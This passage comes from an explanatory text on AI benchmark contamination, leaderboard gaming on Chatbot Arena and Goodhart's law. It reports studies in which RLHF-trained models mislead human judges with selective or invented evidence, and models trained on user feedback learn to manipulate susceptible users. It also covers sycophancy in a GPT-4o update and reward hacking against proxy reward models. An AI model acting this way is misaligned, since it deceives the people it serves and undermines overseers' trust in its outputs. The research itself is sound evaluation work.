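Recall probes are therefore a poor measure of how many points exposure added. They are also likely to miss reworded test questions in the training data, because they depend on the original text.

A twin test can catch some of what a recall probe misses, since it measures the effect on scores directly. But it can miss training that also raises scores on the twin. In the MuSR experiment, training on duplicates of half the items raised scores equally on the other half. Scores on a twin written in the same style would probably rise too, so the comparison would show no drop. The leading models' small drops on GSM1k are good evidence that they were not relying on memorised answers, but they don't rule out heavy training on problems of the same type.

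A matched test like GSM1k can also leak into training data once it is published, as any other test can, and Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest. Comparing current models' scores on GSM1k and GSM8K would reveal little anyway, because the best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024.

### Splits by publication date

A cheaper approach is to use questions that did not exist when the model was trained. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects problems from programming contests and records their release dates. Testers can then compare a model's results on problems released before and after its training cutoff. Jain and colleagues found that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems that the site LeetCode published from about September 2023, which suggested that the models had trained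 on earlier ones.

A drop like this could also mean that the contest problems became harder. Comparing models whose training data end at different dates helps separate the two explanations. If the problems became harder, every model should start to do worse at about the same time, whereas if the models saw earlier problems in training, each model's results should fall after its own cut-off date.

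Date splits do not guarantee that a problem is new to the model. A new contest problem may closely resemble an old one, and a developer may have added recent data in later training without announcing it. An agent with web access could also find a published answer during the test. A fair comparison of two models can use only problems newer than both cut-offs, which limits the sample. With 50 problems, the standard error of a 50% score is about 7 percentage points.

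### Contaminating a model on purpose

None of these methods can show exactly how much a given exposure raises a score, because nobody knows how the same model would have done without it. Researchers can find out by adding test questions to the training data themselves. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models from scratch on web text into which they had inserted questions from seven benchmarks at random points. They inserted some questions 4 times and others up to 144 times, and left out 10,000. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that a study of a model called Chinchilla had found to be efficient.

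| Parameters | Never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Seeing test questions four times in training added 6 points to the smallest model's score on them and about 16 points to the scores of the two largest. After 12 exposures, the smallest model did better on the questions it had seen than the largest model did on unseen questions, although the smallest had less than a tenth as many parameters.

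More training on other text made the effect fade. When the smallest model trained on 15 times as much text, 12 exposures spread over the run no longer made a detectable difference. In another run, the researchers inserted all the questions early. After the model had trained on another 100 tokens of clean text per parameter, even 144 exposures had no detectable effect.

They then checked this on a larger model, OLMo-7B, by resuming its training from a saved intermediate version. Four exposures raised its accuracy by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training, leaving about 2 points. Many recent models train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so a few copies of a test scattered through the early data probably matter less than people feared.

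*The Contamination Paradox* suggests why the same leak can have a large effect on one model and a negligible effect on another. Whether a model memorises a test depends on its number of parameters and on how much memorising the test would reduce its overall training error. In an enormous dataset, a few thousand test questions contribute almost nothing to that error. A model can also memorise an item without benefiting from it. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that separated memorisation from benefit, in which larger models and more repetitions both increased the benefit.

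The reassurance applies mainly to test items that appear early in training. If they appear in the last stages, as ZebraLogic's did in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, the model has little further training in which to forget them.

### Equal training before the comparison

Developers can train a model on the test task without including any test questions, so searching the training data for those questions won't reveal it. They may add other questions in the benchmark's format, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) proposes giving every model the same large amount of training for the task before comparing scores, which doesn't require detecting any earlier training on it.

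They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. To compare the two groups at equal amounts of training compute, they fitted this formula:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is training compute, c is the point at which a model starts to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at the same training compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

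The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. The difference between newer and older models shrank to half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. The older models, some of which had scored no better than guessing, improved greatly, while most of the newer ones gained little.

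To check the method, they created a score gap with a known cause. They trained copies of the older models on the task data, which put the copies about 9 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22 points ahead on GSM8K. Training both the copies and the originals on more of the same data removed the lead.

The researchers tested the models on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, each in two question formats, and the change of format showed what the newer models had learned. MMLU normally lists four options and asks the model to pick one. ARC and HellaSwag, which test school science and common sense, usually use a "cloze" format, in which the model never sees a list of options and the software compares the probabilities the model gives to each possible completion.

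| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, multiple choice after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

Only the gaps in the multiple-choice column were significant. If the newer models had memorised MMLU's answers, they should have kept much of their lead when the format changed, and memorisation would not explain why they led on ARC and HellaSwag only when the options were listed. The better explanation is that they had become good at answering multiple-choice questions and did not know much more than older models trained with similar compute.

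The adjustment also changed comparisons between model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed similar trends. The improvement since November 2023 in the best accuracy available for a given amount of training compute shrank to about a sixth of its unadjusted size.

Equal training also bears on the dispute over sudden jumps in ability. On MMLU, scores began to rise above guessing at around 10²² calculations of training compute. Once models had trained on 64,000 task examples, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰, so models that were much smaller could already do the task. Switching from accuracy to the Brier score had not removed the jump. In this case, part of what looked like a new ability in large models was probably familiarity with the type of question.

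Newer models could still be better than older ones despite these results. The comparison holds training compute fixed, and developers have generally used more of it for newer models. It also leaves out the cost of running a model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to train but has almost nine times as many parameters and costs far more to use.

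### Whether training for the test is worth having

Some training on the test task teaches things that people want a model to know. The researchers trained models on 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare them for GSM8K. If a model learned from those problems to solve unfamiliar word problems, its capability at such problems increased by the definition adopted earlier.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues agree that training for the test is acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The analogy is a good argument for equal preparation. But altitude training also makes people better runners at altitude, so the analogy does not settle whether the advantage models gain from training for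 the test is real.

Changing the test's format is a better way to find out whether a higher score reflects a more general ability. On MMLU, the newer models' lead vanished with the cloze format, so most of it was skill at multiple choice, which has little use outside exams. GSM8K had no such check. The newer models' 19-point lead there may well have been a real improvement in arithmetic, though older models could make the same improvement with a little extra training.

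Adjusted scores are more useful to a company that plans to train a base model further on its own tasks, because they are closer to the performance it will end up with. Unadjusted scores, preferably in several formats, are more useful to someone who will use a finished model as it is. Making the adjustment requires training every model in the comparison, which most outside testers can't do when the developers don't release the weights.

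### The GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026 a German consortium released Soofi S, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. Its developers included reworded practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks in the training data to teach the model the benchmarks' formats, which is training on the test task. They had meant to use only the benchmarks' training questions, but after the release, people who examined the published data found reworded questions from the test set of GPQA, a science benchmark, in both English and German.

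According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), GPQA's test questions got into the training data because of how they were labeled. GPQA has no separate training set, and the site that hosts it files all the test questions under the default name "train", which the consortium's software used to select questions. An audit found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, none of which the developers had used to evaluate the model.

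Nobody had noticed the leak during training. The model's score on the affected GPQA tasks rose from 32.3 to 43.4, but steadily and no faster than its scores on other tests. Although an unusual jump would have been a warning, the lack of one did not show that the data was clean. The 11-point rise also doesn't measure the effect of the leak, because the model was improving at other things at the same time. Separating the two effects would require a second training run without the GPQA questions.

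The developers removed GPQA from the evaluation of all 16 models in their comparison, and the ranking stayed the same. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) now excludes GPQA from its averages. The developers had earlier reported a 9.6-point advantage on GPQA Diamond over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, but that figure is unreliable. The Decoder also reports that a member of the consortium, Ellamind, confirmed the overall results with test data it had withheld. This support is limited because Ellamind helped build the model and the report's averages also leave out a "withdrawn held-out benchmark group".

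The consortium now checks its training data against all test questions, whatever their labels. Outsiders could find the error only because the data were public. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that most developers don't publish how much their training data overlap with the tests they report, and that third parties can't measure this without the data. A similar mistake in a closed model could easily go unnoticed.

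### Private benchmarks saturate too

Keeping test questions secret makes accidental contamination much less likely. If leaks were the main reason benchmarks stop being useful, private benchmarks should stay useful longer than public ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 language benchmarks and found no meaningful difference between the two.

A benchmark is saturated when the top models have nearly reached its ceiling and chance could explain the differences between them. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the two best scores by September 2026 were 95.45% and 95.20%, a difference of half a question on a 198-question test. Vals AI announced in *GPQA Diamond* (2026) that it no longer runs the test on new models.

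Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference. S is 1 if the five models have equal scores and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. The researchers count an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

That count depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of items instead of the number of items. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 400 items and the fifth best scores 85%. Using 20 instead of 400 gives an S of 0.79, which counts as highly saturated, while the usual formula gives 0.01. When the researchers compared the two methods, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same category.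 The comparison between kinds of benchmark is therefore more trustworthy than the count.

Even so, the study compared 56 public benchmarks with only 4 private ones, so it could have detected only a very large difference in saturation rates. If private benchmarks were half as likely to saturate, at 25% instead of 50%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that two or more of the four were saturated.

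A second problem is that S measures the spread between the top models' scores, not whether those scores are too high. S would rise if all five models had trained on the test, because their scores would bunch together, but it might fall if only one had and it pulled ahead. Scores can also bunch together because all the models have mastered the task, which would saturate even a perfectly secret test. Similar values of S for public and private benchmarks are therefore compatible with a lot of contamination or with none.

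The study is better evidence against relying on secrecy to keep a benchmark useful. Age and the number of items predicted saturation most consistently, although the effect of item count is partly built into the formula, since more items mean a smaller standard error. The link with age was modest. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and that trend alone was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues think that developers gradually optimise for any fixed test, even without seeing its questions, but they accept that their data can't identify the cause. Another possible explanation is that older benchmarks were easier.

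A more direct test of contamination would compare a model's scores on public and private items from the same benchmark. Assigning items to the two groups at random would make the groups equally hard on average, so a model that did clearly better on the public items would probably have benefited from exposure to them. Soon after publication, this comparison would work much like GSM1k, but without anyone having to write a matching test years later.

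## Raising a proxy while the objective stays fixed

The sixth premise is that nobody optimised the score itself or selected a result for being high. A benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for an objective that is harder to measure, such as programming skill. Developers can raise the proxy by making progress on the objective, but they can also exploit the differences between the two. Training for the test can do this, as can testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result, which needs no extra training.

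### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. In the 1960s, the demand for money had followed interest rates closely, so officials expected to control the money supply by changing interest rates. The relationship broke down in the early 1970s, after officials began relying on it. Goodhart concluded that any such statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

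The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar observation in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He wrote that the more a society bases decisions on a number, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more the number distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. School tests were one of his examples. Campbell's law adds that the objective itself can suffer, as when teachers drop subjects that are not on the test.

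Both laws describe tendencies, and neither predicts how far a particular measure will drift from its objective. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways this drift can happen.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy contains error, so choosing the highest score also favours lucky errors | A developer tests many versions of a model and publishes the best score |
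| Extremal | The proxy tracks the objective in the usual range but not at extreme values | A model that grades answers is accurate on ordinary ones but gives top marks to some very strange ones |
| Causal | The proxy and the objective occur together, but changing the proxy does not change the objective | Good answers are often detailed, so a developer trains a model to write longer ones |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the proxy | A program earns a high win rate by sending a meaningless reply designed to confuse the grader |

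Repeating the measurement corrects only the regressional kind. A grader that likes long answers will like them just as much the second time.

### Score inflation in schools

Schools provide some of the clearest evidence, because pupils sometimes take two tests of the same subject and only one matters to the school. In 1991 Daniel Koretz and colleagues described an American school district that had replaced its mathematics test with a similar one from another publisher. Third-grade scores immediately fell by about half a school year, then took four years to recover. When the researchers gave a sample of pupils the old test, which teachers no longer prepared them for, scores on it had fallen by about half a school year. The recovery on the new test therefore came mostly from familiarity with that test.

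Other studies compared state tests with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that has no consequences for individual schools. In Kentucky in the early 1990s, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, but NAEP scores did not improve.

Stephen Klein and colleagues at the research organisation RAND compared Texas's results on its state test and on NAEP in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000). Gains on the state test were several times larger than those on NAEP. The gap between white pupils and pupils of colour shrank quickly on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP. The two tests did not cover exactly the same material, which could explain some of the difference in the size of the gains but does not easily explain the opposite trends in the gap. Some of the improvement was real,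 however, as Texas fourth-graders' NAEP scores in mathematics rose more than the national average.

Koretz points out that teachers under pressure can teach better, spend more time on tested topics, coach pupils in the test's question styles, or cheat. AI developers have similar options when they prepare a model for a benchmark, and these also differ greatly in how much they improve anything besides the score.

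### How much the best of many results owes to luck

Suppose that a developer tests n versions of a model, and that the score of version i is

Xᵢ = Qᵢ + εᵢ

Here Q is the version's true quality and ε is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the standard error of the score. If all the versions have the same quality q, the highest score is q plus the largest error. If the errors are also independent and normally distributed, the expected highest score is q + eₙσ, where eₙ depends only on the number of versions, n.

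| Versions tested (n) | Expected gain in the best score, in standard errors (eₙ) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |

With 27 equally good versions, the best score is about two standard errors too high. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around it would lie entirely above the true quality about half the time, because the calculation assumes that only one version was tested.

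In practice, some versions are better than others. Suppose that their true quality also follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The scores then have a variance of τ² + σ², of which τ² comes from real differences. The expected quality of a version that scored X is

μ + r(X − μ), where r = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The developer should expect a fraction r of the gain to be real. If σ is 2 points and τ is 1 point, r is 0.2. The highest-scoring of 27 versions would then score about 4.5 points above the average version, but its expected advantage in quality would be 0.9 points. If τ were 4 points instead, r would be 0.8.

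*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies a correction of this kind to AI models. It estimates each model's capability from many benchmarks, then pulls the estimate towards the average for models that went on sale in the same month, moving the least precise estimates the most.

The formula assumes that very large errors are rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are enormous, strong optimisation can push the proxy up without limit while adding almost nothing to the objective. In that case, the share of the proxy's gain that reflects a gain in the objective falls as optimisation gets stronger.

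Luck is easy to correct for if the developer can test the chosen version again. The second test has a new error that did not influence the choice, so the expected score on that test equals the version's true quality.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, is a website where people send the same request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, while a model with a 17-point lead should win only 52%.

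In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on about 2 million of these contests. They found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model and see the scores privately, while only the released version's score became public. They counted 27 private models from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, as well as 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies.

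To measure how much luck could affect a score, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a 95% confidence interval of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. With that error, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time, so this gap is not unusual. But scores on the leaderboard were so close together that a gap of this size could move a model several places. With the same standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would score, on average, about 22 points above the model's true score.

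Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It also objected to the paper's simulation of the gain from private testing, which the paper gives as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that the result depended on how much variation between versions the researchers had assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

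Arena's estimate is plausible. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a win rate is about 0.9 percentage points, or 6 points on Arena's scale, so the best of 50 equally good versions would gain about 14 points by luck. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions would require much more variation in scores than luck alone would produce. Even if the standard error were 11 points, as in the test with identical copies, the formula implies that more than 80% of such a gain would reflect voters' real preference for the chosen version.

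Arena believes that finding that version benefits everyone. This is a reasonable defence of private testing, but it does not justify keeping the other scores private. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address this point. Publishing all the scores would let readers see how many attempts a developer needed and estimate how much of its result was luck.

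### The Llama 4 episode and the new rules

In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on Chatbot Arena for an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. It released a different version to the public, which ranked 32nd when Arena tested it. That drop is far too large to be explained by luck in picking the best-scoring of 27 variants. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

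Arena has since changed its rules several times. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025, if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the released model's score was "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes. Under a broader rule from September 2025, recorded in LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the score of any model tested anonymously before release is "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also required developers who wanted a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one they would release.

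The written confirmation addresses the Llama 4 problem, and new votes are the right way to correct for luck. But if Arena adds the new votes to the old ones, they only reduce the original error, and half of it remains when there are as many new votes as old. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each developer to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still allows multiple private versions and reports their results only to the developer.

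### Learning what the voters like

New votes can't remove an advantage that comes from tailoring a model to Arena's users. Developers can learn about those users from the requests their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while the 83 open-weight models combined had received about 30%. Past requests help predict future ones, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

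To test how much the data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different proportions of Arena data. They compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests taken from Arena, and also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
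| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena rightly objects that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment does not show how human votes would change. The flat MMLU scores are also weak evidence that the improvement was specific to Arena, because a model can get better at helping people without knowing more answers to exam questions. Open-ended requests from another source would have been a better comparison. The experiment does show that a moderate amount of data from the same users can double a model's win rate on a test built from their requests.

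### Copies and chosen opponents

A developer can benefit from luck even if every version is public. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that submitting copies of a model gives the developer extra chances of a high rank. Small errors are enough to change a model's rank because the top models are so close. When the paper was written, the first-ranked model on Arena won only 58% of its votes against the twentieth.

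The proposed remedy makes each developer rank its own models. If the votes produce a different order, all the models involved in the mismatch get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer submits a model and a copy, and ranks the original first. If the copy happens to score higher, both get the original's score. If the original scores higher, it keeps the score it would have had without the copy. Either way, the copy doesn't benefit the developer, apart from a small effect on the other models' scores.

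That small effect comes from changing the opponents each model faces. Hays and colleagues prove that it shrinks as votes accumulate if all voters share the same underlying preferences. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found much larger effects on preference rankings. Adding ten copies of a carefully chosen model raised one model from 19th to 4th place, though gains of one to seven places were more typical. Real voters have different tastes, which may explain why the effect was larger than the theory suggests.

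### Adjusting votes for style and length

Voters and model graders both tend to favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024) showed this by telling one GPT-4 model to be either concise or verbose. Its win rate, as judged by another GPT-4 model, was 22.9% with concise answers and 64.3% with verbose ones, although its weights were the same. A statistical adjustment for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%.

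Arena's operators introduced a similar adjustment for human votes in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). They estimate the probability that model A beats model B as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B + β·z)))

R is each model's strength, z contains the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, and β measures how much each difference sways voters. Estimating R and β together gives the strength each model would have if both answers had the same style. Length mattered far more than formatting. The adjustment inverted some rankings even though the votes were the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B moved up, while GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini moved down.

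The adjustment can remove too much, because a longer answer may cover something the other left out, which is a good reason to prefer it. It can also remove too little, because it corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure, and some features, such as flattery, are harder to measure than the number of headings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 the operators found two more biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies also had an advantage. Arena now corrects for both.

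### When the learned reward rises and the true reward falls

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices to predict which answers they would prefer. The reward model is a proxy for what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effects of optimizing too hard for this proxy.

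"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model's weights to earn more reward. To compare them, the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's, using the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence. Call this distance d. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 27 answers gives a distance of about 1.5 and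 choosing from 1,000 gives about 2.4. The gold score, measured from the original model's level, closely followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method and reward model. α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it later. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses its entire gain by twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero when d is 5. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

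Random error like that in the selection formula can't produce this decline. With normally distributed errors, a fixed share of every proxy gain carries over to the objective, so the objective improves more slowly than the proxy but never gets worse on average. A decline requires the proxy to become misleading for unusual answers, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Larger reward models and more reward-model training data both improved the result. However, the gold score was itself a model's output, so the exact curves may not hold for people's real preferences.

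Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later observed the same pattern in methods that learn directly from people's choices without a separate reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) proved that best-of-n sampling can get worse when n, the number of candidates, is too large, and proposed a cautious alternative that does not get worse as n grows. For benchmarks, this mainly means that a steadily rising proxy does not guarantee that the objective is rising, even if the two rose together at first.

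### Approval without correctness

Human approval is a proxy too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards designed to reflect what people would approve of. People then had 3 to 10 minutes per item to judge whether the answers were correct.

Training made people more likely to approve the models' answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for questions about passages and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. The trained models were better at defending wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and could pass simple checks while failing thorough ones.

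A score can rise just because people accept more wrong answers. If half the answers are correct both before and after training, and people accept correct answers equally often, then accepting wrong answers 24 percentage points more often raises overall approval by 12 points. The judges in this experiment had little time and the models were small by current standards, so the figures are not estimates for today's products. The remedy is still to check a sample of approved answers against a reliable key.

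OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and small trials with users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company gave their impressions too little weight.

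Averages can also hide harm to a minority. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Marcus Williams et al., 2025) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally.

### Why a proxy is rarely safe to optimise

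Joar Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition of a safe proxy in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Let J₁(π) be the expected value of the objective under a policy π, which is a way of behaving, and let J₂(π) be the expected value of the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the objective. The proxy is unhackable if no such pair exists.

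Arena's "steerability" score for agents originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. The more mistakes a model made, the more chances it had to earn credit, and a model that made none earned no credit. A model could therefore raise its score by working less carefully and quickly fixing its mistakes when corrected, even though this could leave the user worse off. In September 2026 Arena changed the measure to count every turn, including those that needed no correction.

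Skalse and colleagues proved that almost no proxy is unhackable when a system can choose from all possible policies, including random mixtures. The only exceptions are proxies that rank every policy in the same order as the objective, and trivial cases in which the proxy or the objective is constant. Suppose the objective is a + b, where a is the quality of a model's code and b is the quality of its explanations, and the proxy measures only a. A change that raises a by 1 and lowers b by 2 improves the proxy and harms the objective. Giving b some weight in the proxy helps, but unless the proxy weights a and b equally, some trade-off between them will still raise the proxy and lower the objective.

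The definition is very strict, because a single harmful pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never find it. If only a limited set of policies is available, useful unhackable proxies can exist. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) offers a more practical definition. The proxy must correlate with the objective under ordinary behaviour, and optimising it counts as hacking only if the objective ends up worse than under that behaviour. The paper also shows that limiting how far optimisation moves behaviour from the ordinary can guarantee some improvement in the objective. This fits the experiments with reward models, where the early gains were real.

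### Developers and benchmark designers as players

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models competition between developers as a game. The benchmark's designer first chooses how to test the models. Each developer then decides how much effort to put into training its model for the benchmark. A model's score depends on its capability and this effort, and the developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of the effort.

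The game is in a Nash equilibrium when no developer could do better by changing only its own effort. Chen and colleagues prove that this can happen only if no developer spends any effort on the benchmark. In an equilibrium, the least capable model comes last anyway, so its developer would waste any effort. The developer of the next model can then keep it ahead without effort, and the same reasoning applies to each model up the ranking.

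But zero effort is stable only if overtaking the next model always costs at least as much as the higher rank is worth. Suppose first place is worth $10 million more than second, and overtaking the leader would take $1 million of extra training. The second developer will spend the money, the leader will respond, and they will never reach a stable outcome. Any stable outcome would rank the models in the right order. The theory therefore predicts a continuing race rather than a stable but wrong ranking, especially on benchmarks where scores are close.

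One remedy is to give every model the same training for the task before testing it, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did when they compared older and newer models. Extra training has diminishing returns, so once every model has had plenty, a model needs far more to overtake another. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect with five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, a test of common sense. Without equal training, 18 additional training steps would have been enough to change the ranking. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would have taken at least 384,668 more.

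The larger figure is extrapolated from curves fitted to only 3,000 steps, so its exact value is unreliable, though the direction is convincing. The theory also assumes that capability is a single quantity and that the more capable of two equally prepared models always scores higher. Equal training can therefore discourage developers from preparing for a test, but it can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

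Other models of the competition allow for several capabilities. In the simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than users' needs justify, and too little to communication at some stages and to safety at others. A developer that follows the scores invests in the wrong mix of capabilities, even if every gain in its score reflects a real improvement. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that developers may try to influence which skills a benchmark rewards, and that this becomes more profitable as more depends on the score. These results follow largely from the models' assumptions. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) examined real leaderboards and found that the top had become more crowded in overall performance, but that some developers still had distinct strengths.

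### Whether competition still produces progress

Hardt (2025) argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks have still driven real progress, and Quanta Magazine reports that he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He acknowledges that they encourage gaming and that Goodhart's law is a warning against competitive pressure on a measure.

ImageNet is the best example of competition raising a proxy and much of the objective with it. Researchers competed on it for years, under the incentives described by Goodhart's law, and the neural networks that won proved useful far beyond the benchmark. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models that ranked higher on ImageNet also tended to do better on other image datasets.

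Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 for *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* and found misaligned incentives and gaming among the recurring problems. But they selected publications that mainly criticised benchmarks, so the review is a good guide to what can go wrong but not to how often it does.

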